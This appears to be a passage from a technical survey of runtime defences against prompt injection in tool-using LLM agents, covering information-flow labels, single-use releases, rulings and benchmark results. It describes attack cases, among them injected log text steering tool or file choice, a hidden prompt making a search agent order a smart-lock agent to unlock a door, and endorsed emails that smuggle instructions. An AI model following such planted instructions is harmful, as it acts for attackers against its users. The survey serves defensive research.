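Santos-Grueiro calls this code a declassifier, but since it raises the integrity of a value, it performs endorsement. The same text can be acceptable in one field and not in another:

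| Text from the log | Intended field | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the failed file | File path | Allowed with a release for that field |
| The same path | CI target | Refused, because the release names another field |
| Name of a production database tool | Tool | Refused, because only the task policy and a trusted registry can authorize a tool |
| The word "approved" | Approval state | Refused without a reference to an approval in trusted records |
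| The line reporting the failure | Quoted evidence in a comment | Allowed as plain data |

The check covers what influenced a value as well as where its characters came from. A tool's name may be in the trusted registry, but if text in the log led the model to pick that tool, CXI treats the choice as untrusted.

CXI must therefore determine what influenced each field, but once a model has read the log, the log could influence all of them. CXI therefore produces the protected fields separately. If the operator runs the model itself, the runtime can generate each field in a fresh pass whose prompt contains only trusted state and releases valid for that field. With a hosted model, one call extracts typed facts from the log, and another fills in the fields without access to the log. This applies the split between a quarantined model and a planner to individual fields. A faster method keeps one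 shared context and blocks the model's attention to the log while it writes a protected field. The runtime must also block attention to any text the model generated after reading the log, since that text can still carry the log's influence.

### Opaque data and exact effects

The quoted log line in the last row of the table is *opaque data*. The agent may copy it into a comment, where it keeps its record of origin and cannot authorize any action. If another agent later reads the comment, the line counts as attacker-writable text again. This rule addresses the laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents. The policy's author also has to know what the receiving service does with comments, because copying a stranger's text into one is unsafe if a bot obeys commands written there.

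A patch needs different treatment because the agent writes it in response to the log. Its content legitimately depends on untrusted text, and no simple type can describe a safe patch. CXI requires *exact-effect authorization*. Trusted code works out what the patch would do to the repository: the starting commit, the paths, the old and new contents of each file, and any changes to permissions, links or names. A validator then accepts or rejects that specific change. Santos-Grueiro's validator rejects forbidden paths, installation hooks, writes to secrets, links that lead outside the repository, and changes that disable CI. Each approval covers one change to one commit, so the same patch needs a new approval if the repository is at a different commit.

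For a shell command, trusted code assembles the arguments, environment and working directory, and the authorization also sets the limits on files, network access and processes. For a database command, the authorization covers the parsed statement, the database role and what the statement may write.

All these checks come together in six steps:

1. The host converts the proposed call into an *action manifest*, a standard record of the action and the state in which it will run.
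2. It checks that every protected field has valid authority.
3. It checks that the effect of every patch, command or similar payload matches an authorized effect.
4. It checks that the call itself may happen, which requires a capability (in Hardy's sense) tied to this manifest.
5. It spends the capability and receives a lease, a permit to execute.
6. It runs the call through the controlled tool, which accepts only calls with a lease.

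Step 4 is necessary because a call can be harmful even if all its fields are valid. For example, text in the log might make the agent repeat a write to a production system. Tying every approval to the manifest prevents anyone from combining an approval for one action with the contents of another. If anything in the action changes after the checks, its digital fingerprint changes and the host will not run it.

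### Safe actions and finished tasks

Santos-Grueiro counts safety and task success separately. An "escape" is a field, effect or call that reaches a tool without the authority that the policy requires. In 400 episodes of work on code repositories, there were no escapes, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks, or 58%. The other 169 episodes ended in one of three ways:

- In 73, the host could not parse the model's output.
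- In 61, it could parse the output, but the effect received no authorization.
- In 35, the host authorized and executed the action, but the task still failed.

Of the 266 episodes that passed the checks and ran, about one in eight did not achieve what the user wanted. For example, a patch can change only permitted files and still fail to fix the bug.

The second live test covered 720 AgentDojo episodes and 1,739 model calls across six defence conditions. Safe completions totalled 199, or 28% of episodes, but this pools all six conditions and is not CXI's own completion rate. The conditions with exact-effect authorization admitted 204 actions, none of which was an escape.

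The models would not have been safe without the checks. Given a choice between an authorized and an unauthorized action, open-weight models picked the unauthorized one in 196 of 300 adversarial cases. A prompt that explained the policy reduced this to 67. In 192 prepared cases, a format check that covered only field names and types let every unauthorized action through, while CXI stopped them all and still admitted the legitimate calls.

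Zero escapes is evidence that the host enforced its policy, but the definition of an escape assumes that the policy is correct. Writing such a policy takes substantial work. The policies for 24 tools and other sinks covered 149 fields, 85 of them protected, and needed 141 validator tests. The first audit found 18 problems, nine of high severity. They included payloads whose effects the policy had missed and approvals in ordinary language that it accepted. The system's own designer made these mistakes, so other organizations probably will make similar ones.

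### A valid value can still be the wrong one

Suppose the log contains the path `src/lexer.py`, but the failed test was for `src/parser.py`. Both files exist at permitted paths, so either would pass validation. Someone who can write to the log can therefore choose any file that the validator accepts.

A value from a trusted source can still be the wrong one. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trusted and the address is genuine, but the user did not ask to send the summary to the legal team.

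The IntentFlow system compares such values with a list of what the user requested. A model draws up the list from the request alone, and a directory maintained by hand turns "my manager" into an address. In 50 test cases where a wrong value came from trusted material, IntentFlow blocked all 50, while a check on origin alone blocked none. A simplified check based on CaMeL also blocked all 50 by requiring each value to appear word for word in the request. But it refused 16 of 50 legitimate requests because the users had referred to a person or server by a description or nickname. IntentFlow allowed all 50 legitimate requests.

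The benchmark supplied correct lists of what each user wanted, so this result tests the comparison, not the model's reading of the request. The directory is another weak point. In a separate test of server addresses, IntentFlow refused 16 of 30 legitimate requests. It also checks content more loosely than destinations. In the main benchmark, 24 of 32 attempts succeeded in corrupting content fields, such as an email's subject or a file's text.

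*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) applies a more general rule to an agent that operates a computer through its screen. First, a component that has not seen the untrusted value works out what to expect, using only trusted sources. Ordinary code then compares the value with that expectation. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends `termcolor`. Asking a second model whether this is the right package would be unsafe, because an attacker could choose a package name that includes text meant to persuade the model. Instead, the planner can use what it knew before the task began, and code checks whether the recommended name matches. For an email address, the expectation can come from the user's contact book. An attacker can make the check fail, but cannot make it accept a value that doesn't match the expectation.

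Seip and colleagues tested this on 78 tasks in which the attacker's value had the same type as the correct one. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner, the attack succeeded against an undefended agent in 38.5% of tasks and never succeeded against their agent. Their agent also completed more of the tasks, 69.2% compared with 60.3%. On a benchmark of 99 harmless web tasks, however, it completed 49.5%, compared with 91.9% for the undefended agent.

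Part of this loss seems unavoidable. If a user asks for a laptop with certain features, the seller's listing may be the only place that describes them. The method works best when a trusted source contains the answer and the untrusted text only helps the agent find it. Someone must still decide which sources to trust. Seip and colleagues accept GitHub as a reference for some values because the agent could not otherwise complete the tasks that need them, even though strangers can publish there.

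### Whether a model may clear data

Some released values cannot be checked against an expected value. For example, before an agent sends a summary to an outsider, the system has to check whether it reveals anything from a private medical record. Matching text is not enough, because a paraphrase may share no words with the record. A language model can compare meanings, but it can also make mistakes or be manipulated.

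In FlowSeal, which Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) present in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, a model makes the final decision on some releases, but code determines when to call it. Sensitive records carry labels that name their owner and permitted recipients. Code intercepts every tool call, tracks which protected records the agent has read, and checks the recipient of anything the agent tries to write or share. It always allows recipients on the owner's trusted list and always refuses those on a blocked list. For anyone else, it sends the protected records and the proposed message to a separate model, which must return SAFE or BLOCKED. This model does not see the agent's conversation, and the agent cannot bypass it.

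Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorized recipient in FlowSeal unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE. The proof covers the code around the checker, but not the hardest judgement, which the model makes. In tests with eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless requests, close to the 75.9% completed with the most useful prompt-based defence.

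The case for using a model is clearest when the checker is replaced with a fixed answer. These figures come from one of the attacks and the same set of harmless requests:

| Decision for unknown recipients | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always refuse | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always allow | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The zero is partly due to the setup, in which data owners ignored every request for permission. FlowSeal was also too cautious when owners were willing to consent. It delivered only 32.7% of the records it should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences. Its agent also asked for consent less often. The checker sometimes misses reworded secrets and sometimes blocks a message that mentions a record without revealing its contents.

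The checker is also only partly isolated. It never reads the outsider's messages, but it reads a draft by an agent that has, so an attacker's words could reach it through the draft. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their threat model, so the low leak rates are not evidence that the checker would resist text written to manipulate it.

Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, give the model less authority. Their system watches groups of agents that divide a task among themselves. A model reads the agents' messages and tool records and fills in a form with labels from a fixed list, supporting quotations and any doubts. One label, for example, means that an agent has accessed credentials, and another that data is about to leave the system. Ordinary code passes the labels from step to step and holds back irreversible actions. It releases an action only if all of these conditions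 are met:

- The assigned, harmless task requires the action.
- The task authorizes its target.
- The action does not match a forbidden pattern, such as credentials flowing into an external message.

The model's explanation can supply evidence for these checks, but it cannot remove a label or authorize a release. If the model returns a label not on the list, the action stays on hold. The same completed forms always lead to the same decision, so an auditor can see which rule blocked an action and which evidence triggered that rule.

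Across 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks, 12.7% of attacks succeeded with SafeFlow and 69.3% without a defence. SafeFlow completed 88.9% to 92.4% of harmless tasks, depending on the benchmark, a few points below the undefended system. Dai and colleagues also planted text aimed at SafeFlow's own model. The most effective text, which falsely claimed that the action was authorized, raised the attack success rate only to 15.4%. Attacks that disguised the evidence or spread it across agents succeeded more often, at 21% to 25%.

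These remaining attacks show that keeping the model out of release decisions does not prevent every leak. If the model fails to notice that a file contains credentials, it may not label the file, and the rules then let the file through as if the model had cleared it. FlowSeal avoids this error by taking its labels from the owner's register of sensitive records, but it depends on the model to recognize content from those records in a new message. The two systems' attack rates are not comparable because the systems faced different tasks and attackers.

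Better evidence can make a model's judgement cheaper and perhaps more accurate. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly each passage in a model's input influenced its output by measuring how small changes to the passage's internal representation shift the output's probabilities. A second model receives the strongest influences and decides whether the flow is acceptable. With this evidence, an 8-billion-parameter model matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 on a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms, at less than one-eightieth of the cost. The second model can still make mistakes, and *GIF*'s mathematical guarantee covers the influence estimate under certain assumptions, not the second model's decision.

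Designers can also limit the damage from a wrong judgement. Garby and colleagues endorse a model's answer only after code has mapped it to one of a small, fixed set of values, and *APPA* (2026) lets a model approve calls only within limits declared in advance. *Kairos* keeps its decision-maker outside the trusted computing base that enforces isolation, so a bad decision cannot let the agent bypass the monitor. *Agent libOS* does not let its classifiers approve anything.

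How much error is acceptable depends on the action and on how often an attacker can try. An occasional mistake may be tolerable for a routine message if fixed rules have already excluded the most sensitive records. For a payment or a command on a production system, requiring an exact match with a value from an independent trusted source is safer, though it refuses more legitimate requests.

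## Permissions to release that are held outside the model and used once

Some releases fail every automatic check even though the user wants them. Alex may decide that Marco should see a summary of Priya's sales preview, although Marco is not one of its permitted readers. Someone then has to grant an exception, which the runtime has to store. If the exception is a sentence in the conversation, such as "Alex approved this", Sofia can forge it by writing the same sentence. If it is a general right to release data, a model that follows Sofia's instructions can use it on messages Alex never saw. Agent libOS and APPA keep exceptions in the runtime's own records, and each exception permits one action.

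### Separate checks on actions and on data

In Agent libOS, agents run as long-lived processes that can load new skills, write their own tools, start child processes and save copies of themselves. These abilities change which actions the model can request, but not which ones the process is allowed to take. The host, the ordinary program that runs the agents, stores each process's rights as records. The model can't gain a right by claiming it in a tool's arguments, and the runtime doesn't treat a person's typed answer to a question as a general permission.

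Before a call reaches an outside service, it must pass a check on the operation, which covers the identity of the process, its capability for the resource (in Hardy's sense), the limits set for the task, any approval the policy requires and the remaining budget. A call that sends data must also pass a check on the flow, which compares the data's label with the recipient's clearance. A process that is allowed to push commits to a company's code server may therefore still be blocked from pushing one that contains a secret.

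The host keeps a register of recipients, with a trust level for each and a limit on how sensitive the data it receives can be. A recipient with no entry counts as untrusted and can receive only data of normal sensitivity. The model can name a recipient but cannot declare it trusted. A call with several recipients has to list them all, so the agent can't get a message cleared for a colleague and then copy in an outsider.

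### A release for one message

Some entries in the register allow sensitive data only on condition that a person approves each sending. The runtime then asks for a release, which it ties to the exact circumstances of the request:

| The release names | It stops working if |
|---|---|
| The process and the operation | another agent or another tool tries to use it |
| The recipient and the register's version number | the host has edited the register since the approval |
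| A digital fingerprint of the exact message | the model changes a word |
| The versions and labels of the source documents | Priya revises the preview or restricts it further |
| The task's limits and, where relevant, the state of the target | either one changes |
| A deadline | the deadline passes |

The fingerprint alone stops the model from swapping the text. The source versions are included because Alex's approval depended on what the documents contained and who could read them at the time.

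A person cannot release data that is more sensitive than the recipient is allowed to receive, or waive the minimum integrity that an operation requires. For example, if a payment tool accepts only trusted input, a release cannot let it act on a stranger's text.

A release doesn't change any labels, so the preview is still secret after the email is sent, and the next email needs its own release. To lower an object's label permanently, a process needs a declassification capability that names that object and carries administrator rights. Raising an object's integrity requires the same capability. The model cannot request either change through the memory tools it normally receives, and a process has the capability only if the host deliberately issued it. The capability is narrower than Flume's *b*−, which covers everything that carries Bob's tag.

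A network failure can make it unclear whether a single-use release has been used. The runtime reserves the release before it contacts the mail server and marks it as spent when the server confirms. If the runtime can establish that it never contacted the server, it restores the release. If the connection drops halfway, the message may have gone out, so the runtime treats the release as spent and doesn't resend. This prevents one approval from producing two emails, though Alex may have to approve the same email again.

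### Copies, child processes and logs

If a saved agent kept a one-time permission, ten copies of that agent could use it ten times. Agent libOS therefore removes every grant with a limited number of uses when it starts a copy from a saved state, along with any that have expired or that the host has revoked. A child process gets only the rights its parent explicitly passes on, which cannot exceed the parent's own. The parent cannot pass on permission to release data, and data handed to the child keeps its labels.

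Agent libOS also keeps a log that links each action to the decision and the approval behind it. The host uses the log to explain what happened and to recover after a crash, but no check accepts a log entry as permission. If an entry recording that Alex approved an email at 10:05 counted as permission, an agent could search the log for old approvals and reuse them.

### APPA checks a call before and after it runs

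APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) is meant for agents that hit a refusal partway through a task and need to continue. Each label consists of a set of permitted readers *R* and a trust level *t*. Combining labels intersects their sets of readers and keeps the lower trust level. In APPA's notation, this is a meet (∧) because the least restricted label is at the top. It is the usual join if more restricted labels are placed higher.

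Before a call, APPA checks the label that the context would have afterwards. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. Suppose a tool fetches a legal file that only staff may read and emails it to an outside lawyer. The context is still open to everyone when the agent makes the call, so a check on the current label would allow it. APPA first joins the file's label to the context's, which restricts the result to staff, so it blocks the call.

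After the call, APPA checks what the tool returned before the model sees it. Any email the call sent has already gone out by then, so this check protects the model's context but not the outside world.

The earlier check also covers reads. If reading a document would raise the context's label, APPA holds the call until the agent accepts the restriction or finds a way to avoid it. The agent can therefore learn before opening the preview that doing so will stop it from writing to Marco.

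### Why more reading never clears a blocked release

If APPA refuses an email because a recipient *m* is not in *R*, the context's permitted readers, no sequence of reads can make the email permissible. Reading data with a set of readers R<sub>d</sub> changes the context's set to *R* ∩ R<sub>d</sub>, which cannot contain *m* because *R* does not. Reads cannot raise the context's trust level either, because the join always keeps the lower level.

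The proof shows that, after a refusal, an agent needs either a ruling from an authority or trusted code that relabels the value involved. An agent told that Marco may not see the figures might instead search Alex's mailbox for a message saying that he may. Even if it finds a real one, the email rightly stays blocked, because the runtime would have to trust the model to distinguish that message from one Sofia wrote.

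APPA can also make a call depend on what has already happened. A policy might require the agent to file a clearance ticket before it sends contract terms to a client, or allow only one announcement of a release. If the ticket is missing, the agent can file it and try again. If the announcement has already gone out, the agent cannot undo that, and only an authority with a specific power to waive the rule can allow another. Requiring a ticket ensures that it is filed before the terms are sent, but not that anyone has thought about whether to send them, since a steered model can file the ticket too.

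A policy has a finite number of labels, recorded effects and requirements. APPA can therefore search every combination reachable from a refusal and either list the routes that would clear the call or show that there are none.

### Rulings, sanitizers, casts and branches

A *ruling* is an authority's permission for one call. APPA fixes the call's complete text and arguments, and the authority, a person or a program, approves exactly that call. APPA obtains the ruling and makes the call in a single step, so the model can never find an unused ruling. The ruling does not change any labels. A mandate written in advance limits what each authority may approve, and the model can give reasons for a call but cannot widen the mandate.

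A *sanitizer* is a registered program that produces a less sensitive version of some data. In one of APPA's test tasks, the agent has to email the name of a new employee's "onboarding buddy", which is in a confidential personnel file. A sanitizer removes the other personal details, and its output gets the label declared in the policy. This is declassification by trusted code, so any detail the sanitizer misses will be released.

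*Casts* handle tools that nobody has labelled. APPA records the missing part of the label as unknown, rather than assuming a default, and lets the agent continue until an action depends on it. APPA then refuses the action unless a cast, such as code that looks up a wiki page's access list, supplies the label.

Each cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may return. APPA writes this as λ ≤ ceiling, where λ is the label returned. If more restricted labels are placed higher in the ordering, the same rule becomes ceiling ⊑ λ, and the "ceiling" is the lowest label the cast can return. A lookup whose ceiling is "all staff" can never make a page public. But the ceiling doesn't stop the lookup from wrongly returning "all staff" for a page that only the personnel department may read.

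A *branch* is a disposable copy of the agent for reading untrusted data. It starts with the parent's conversation and the parent's label. Starting with a clean label would let the agent launder secrets it had already read. From then on the branch's label can rise without affecting the parent's. If Alex's agent uses a branch to read Sofia's issue, there are three ways to finish:

- The parent discards the branch, and its own label stays the same.
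- The branch returns a value with its full label. The parent has to accept any restriction that comes with it.
- The branch returns a value that a sanitizer has processed, or that fits a form the parent fixed before the branch read anything. For Sofia's issue, the form might allow a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component from a list.

Like typed answers in FIDES, the form excludes free text but doesn't stop Sofia from getting a false severity level through. A value that fits the form stays untrusted, or secret, unless the policy allows values of this form to carry a less restrictive label.

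Discarding a branch does not undo its actions. If the branch sent an email, the email stays in the shared history, so an agent can't get around a "send only once" rule by sending from a branch. Rulings do not carry over between parent and branch in either direction.

### One blocked email in both systems

Alex asks the agent to email Marco a two-line summary of Priya's preview. Suppose the host in Agent libOS has registered Marco's address as one that may receive sensitive sales data if there is a release.

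1. The model calls the email tool. The runtime puts the arguments into a standard form and identifies every recipient.
2. The operation check passes, because the process holds a capability for Alex's mail account.
3. The flow check stops the call. The summary has the preview's sensitivity, and Marco's entry requires a release for that.
4. The runtime shows Alex the request, and Alex approves it.
5. The runtime reserves the release, confirms that nothing it names has changed, and contacts the mail server.
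6. The server accepts the message and the release is spent. The preview and the summary keep their labels.

To add a sentence, the model has to start again. If the register had no entry for Marco, the runtime would not offer Alex a release until the host added one.

In APPA, the same request can run into trouble earlier:

1. The agent asks to read the preview. APPA works out that this would cut the context's readers from everyone to {Alex, Priya}, and holds the call.
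2. The agent accepts the restriction and reads the preview.
3. The agent tries to email Marco. APPA refuses, because he is not in {Alex, Priya}, and reports that a ruling could clear the call.
4. Priya, whom the policy names as the authority for these figures, approves the exact email. APPA sends it in the same step.
5. The context's readers are still {Alex, Priya}, so even a thank-you note to Marco would need another ruling.

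The agent could have avoided the refusal at step 2 by having a branch read the preview and return one of two answers, "above target" or "below target". If the policy lets such an answer carry the parent's label, the parent can then email it to Marco. Nobody approves that particular email, because the policy's author decided in advance that such answers were harmless. Once the agent has read the preview itself, a new branch doesn't help, since it inherits the restriction.

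### Orders from one agent to another

A permission held safely outside one model can still do harm if another agent can ask for its use. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which deals with this case. The paper defines privilege escalation as any action that goes beyond the minimum the user's request requires.

In their example, a user installs a web browser application that comes with a search agent. The household already has an agent that controls the smart lock. The search agent's hidden system prompt tells it to have the front door unlocked before each search. When the user searches for something, the search agent broadcasts "Help me unlock the front door", and the lock agent unlocks it, even though the search agent has no access to the unlocking tool. A search agent without that prompt can do the same damage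 if it reads a web page that contains the instruction.

This is Hardy's confused deputy again, and checking the lock agent's rights would not stop it, because unlocking the door is its job. The runtime must check where the order came from. SEAgent keeps a graph of which agents, tools and databases have passed information to which others, and matches it against rules. One rule denies any path, however long, from an unverified agent to a tool whose sensitivity is above "low". *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) also uses a dependency graph, because an ordinary message history does not capture how information moves between agents. In Agent libOS, the host could get the same protection by setting a minimum integrity level for the unlocking tool, since the search agent's message keeps its label when it reaches the lock agent.

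SEAgent blocked every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, where 39.1% succeeded against an undefended agent, but those attacks targeted single agents. There is much less evidence on attacks between agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them, so they worked through the smart-lock case instead. They did run SEAgent on a benchmark with several cooperating agents, but without labels or enforced policies, so they measured only speed, token use and task success.

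On a benchmark of harmless requests, SEAgent raised two false alarms. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could avoid this by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would endorse Wikipedia's content for every later action, although almost anyone can edit the site.

### How long a permission lasts

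When a SEAgent rule requires asking the user, the user can refuse, allow the action for the current round, or choose "Always allow this pattern". The last option adds a permanent rule for that path of agents and tools. A round runs from the user's request until the agents stop making calls.

Permanent privileges have worked well in ordinary software. In *Laminar*, a system that labels the threads of a program, a thread that has read two private calendars announces a meeting time by calling a function that checks that the result contains no secret information and then declassifies it. Fixed code uses the privilege there, for one purpose. A language model with the same privilege could use it for whatever its context suggested:

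| Permission | Example | What a steered model could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing privilege | Flume's *b*−, or the declassifying thread in *Laminar* | Release any data under that label, to anyone, in this session and every later one |
| Relaxation for a session | A rule that lets the agent email outsiders until the current task ends | Release anything it has read or can still read, as often as it likes, until the session ends |
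| Single-use permission | A release in Agent libOS, a ruling in APPA, or CXI's invocation capability | Carry out the approved action once |

With a single-use permission, the attacker has to influence the request before the approval, so a steered model cannot show Alex a harmless email and then send a different one. It can still write a summary that contains more than Alex notices, or keep submitting requests until someone agrees to one.

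Because each permission works only once, an agent that has to send Marco ten updates must request ten releases, whereas one relaxation for the session would cover them all. APPA's branches and sanitizers can reduce the number of requests, but each works only if someone has already judged a whole class of values safe to release.

### Test results

The main test of Agent libOS used 33 scripted tasks, in which no language model chose the actions. The runtime passed all 33, carrying out 119 effects, all authorized, and refusing none that it should have allowed. Two simple wrappers around the tools, one of which asked for confirmation, each allowed 20 unauthorized effects. When the developer removed the code that strips permissions from copied processes, the runtime allowed one unauthorized effect. These results are good evidence that the software works as designed in the cases its developer anticipated.

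Only 12 runs of the complete workflows used a real model. All used the same one, with three runs for each of four kinds of work. Every run was safe and completed its task. In the customer-service runs, the agent had to ignore an instruction planted by a customer and issue exactly one partial refund. Twelve runs are too few to estimate how often an attack would succeed, and the developer doesn't claim otherwise. An injected instruction can still cause any harm that the agent's permissions allow.

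APPA's tests were much larger. AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark, has 24 tasks involving poisoned memory, hijacked agents and stolen data. Bench-Corp, which APPA's designers built, has 20 office tasks such as processing a wire transfer or sending each employee only their own performance review. They ran each task five times with each of three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash), under an ordinary prompt and under one that encouraged the agent to take shortcuts and follow instructions it found in data. The ranges cover all six combinations of model and prompt:

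| | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: attacks succeeded | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | 87–91% | 0% | 64–77% | 0% |
| Two FIDES configurations | 36–46% | 26–35% | 24–74% | 0–31% |
| No enforcement | 88–93% | 30–38% | 83–98% | 12–67% |

APPA barely reduced task completion on Bench-Corp, but reduced it by between 14 and 28 percentage points on AgentThreatBench. Some of that loss comes from the scoring, because three of the memory tasks required an exact phrase that APPA's correct but fixed-form answers did not contain.

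The comparison with FIDES gives little evidence about which design is better. Bench-Corp counts a run as a successful attack if the agent breaks rules about exact recipients, the order of steps or sending something only once. APPA's designers wrote the policies for both systems, but only APPA's policies contained those rules. With DeepSeek and the ordinary prompt, one FIDES configuration completed more AgentThreatBench tasks than APPA (72.5% against 64.2%), though one attack got through.

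A smaller test on Bench-Corp measured blocking attacks separately from recovering after a refusal. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of tasks. It completed 56.5% without branches, and 35% when the agent could not act on the routes listed after a refusal. No attack succeeded in any version, so the checks alone were enough to stop these attacks. More than half of the tasks the full system completed depended on the agent's ways of recovering from a refusal.

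No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA's protection on, but these runs repeated 44 tasks, 20 of which were designed to exercise APPA's own mechanisms. The evaluation left out AgentDojo, partly because GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of that benchmark's planted instructions in 160 runs without a defense.

APPA's designers also have a commercial interest in the result. Two of them, Matvey Kukuy and Ildar Iskhakov, are the chief executive and chief technology officer of Archestra, which makes an open-source gateway that applies fixed policies to every tool call an agent makes. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Kukuy as saying the platform "guarantees 100% protection against data leaks". The claims in APPA's technical description are narrower. They assume the labels, sanitizers and checking code are correct, and they exclude hidden channels that a malicious model could use to leak data.

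## People who endorse data or approve actions

An agent with ten actions to take may need ten single-use permissions. It can instead ask a person to endorse the data behind those actions, and the runtime then treats every later step based on that data as trusted. Endorsement takes less of the person's time, but a mistake does more damage.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential action. The email is honest but labeled "untrusted". If the agent reads it without the user's endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the runtime has to ask for approval ten times. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent completes all ten items without asking again.

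Now suppose that Sofia wrote the email and Alex has to answer the agent's questions:

| | Alex endorses the email | Alex approves each action |
|---|---|---|
| What Alex has to judge | The whole text, before the agent acts on it | One specific action at a time |
| One of the ten items is a payment to Sofia | If Alex overlooks it, the agent pays without asking | The agent asks before it pays |
| A hidden line tells the agent to send Sofia a private file | The agent may send it without asking | The agent asks, because Sofia may not read the file |
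| Effect of one wrong answer | Any later action in the session can follow Sofia's instructions | One harmful action |

The private file is at risk because Kolluri and colleagues use the "either" rule for tools that send data, which allows a send if either the context is trusted or the recipient is a permitted reader. Sofia is still not a permitted reader, but Alex's endorsement of Sofia's text keeps the context trusted, which satisfies the rule. The endorsement therefore also lets Sofia's text trigger a declassification.

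Approvals limit the damage from each mistake, but Alex has to stay alert through all ten approvals. Endorsing the email takes only one careful reading, but Alex must predict what a model will do with the text, including any part the mail program doesn't display. A quarantined model could first extract the tasks into a new variable, so that Alex endorses ten short lines instead of a whole email.

### How Prudentia decides when to ask

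Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. The FIDES planner has no information about which policies apply to its tools, so it may open a variable it doesn't need, taint its own context and have its next call blocked. Prudentia's planner tracks its context's label, and each tool's description states whether the tool is consequential, sends data or is always allowed.

The planner's instructions tell it to call a planning tool before it opens a variable. There it has to justify opening the variable and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can then do one of three things:

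- Leave the variable closed, and pass it to another tool or to a quarantined model.
- Open it without endorsement, which taints the context. This costs nothing if no consequential actions remain.
- Ask the user to endorse the contents, and then open it with the context still trusted.

In one test task, the user wanted descriptions of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The planner determined that it would need no consequential actions after reading the calendar and the email, so it opened both without endorsement and finished without asking the user anything. The policy doesn't cover the reply, so if an attacker had written the email, the user would have received the attacker's link.

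The planner decides which variables to open and when to request an endorsement, but it cannot grant one. The FIDES check on each call still determines when a person must approve an action, and an attacker's text cannot turn it off. That text is also unlikely to prompt a misleading endorsement request, because the planner makes the request before reading it. Once the planner opens one variable without endorsement, Prudentia opens all the others too, since hiding them no longer protects anything.

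Prudentia has no equivalent request for declassifying data. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and approving a specific call takes the situation into account better. Agent libOS ties each human release to a single message for much the same reason. But the "either" rule partly undermines Prudentia's choice, as the case of Sofia's email shows. An operator could require the reader rule even in trusted contexts, but this would lead to more questions.

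### Measuring how often an agent needs help

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of an agent's autonomy. Both count the times a person has to step in because an action doesn't satisfy the policy.

- **Human-in-the-loop (HITL) load** is the total number of interventions across all the tasks the agent completed.
- **TCR@*k***, the task completion rate with at most *k* interventions, is the number of tasks completed with *k* or fewer interventions, divided by the number of all tasks.

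TCR@0 measures what the agent can do without help, and TCR@∞ what it can do with unlimited help. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared the two unfairly. Those studies reported TCR@0 for the defended agent and TCR@∞ for the undefended one, although many real products ask a person before every consequential action. The comparison therefore showed how many fewer tasks the agent completes with a defence, but not how many fewer questions it asks.

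HITL load excludes failed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing tasks that need human help. An endorsement and an approval also count as one intervention each, although an endorsement can expose far more.

The table gives results on AgentDojo with OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, averaged over five runs. Each cell shows TCR@0, with the HITL load in parentheses. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential action. The version with labels asks only when an action would break the policy.

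| Model | Basic agent | Basic agent with labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% (59.4) | 38.4% (39.4) | 50.3% (7.8) | 42.5% (23.8) |
| o3-mini | 24.3% (48.2) | 35.5% (32.4) | 50.1% (18.8) | 59.1% (16.4) |
| o4-mini | 32.8% (48.6) | 42.5% (34.6) | 53.2% (36.8) | 59.4% (19.2) |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% (52.0) | 43.4% (40.4) | 57.1% (41.3) | 72.7% (7.3) |

Labels alone reduced the number of questions by between a fifth and a third, with no loss of completed tasks. Prudentia gained most with GPT-5, where allowing a single intervention raised its completion rate to 79.5%. GPT-4o was the exception, with FIDES completing more tasks than Prudentia without help. FIDES also had a very low load, but this partly reflects failure, since even with unlimited help it completed only 56.3% of tasks, compared with 61.4% for Prudentia and 72.2% for the basic agent. Kolluri and colleagues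 suggest that reasoning models handle the extra machinery better. The machinery also adds expense, and with GPT-4o a task cost about twice as much with Prudentia as with FIDES, or slightly more.

Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. In each of its 84 cases, the user wants to post a comment or upvote a post while planted text tries to divert the agent. The text diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no interventions and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model. These tasks are easy for a system that labels data, because the agent can comment or upvote without reading any untrusted text. The result therefore shows that hiding text works, but is little help in deciding when to ask a person.

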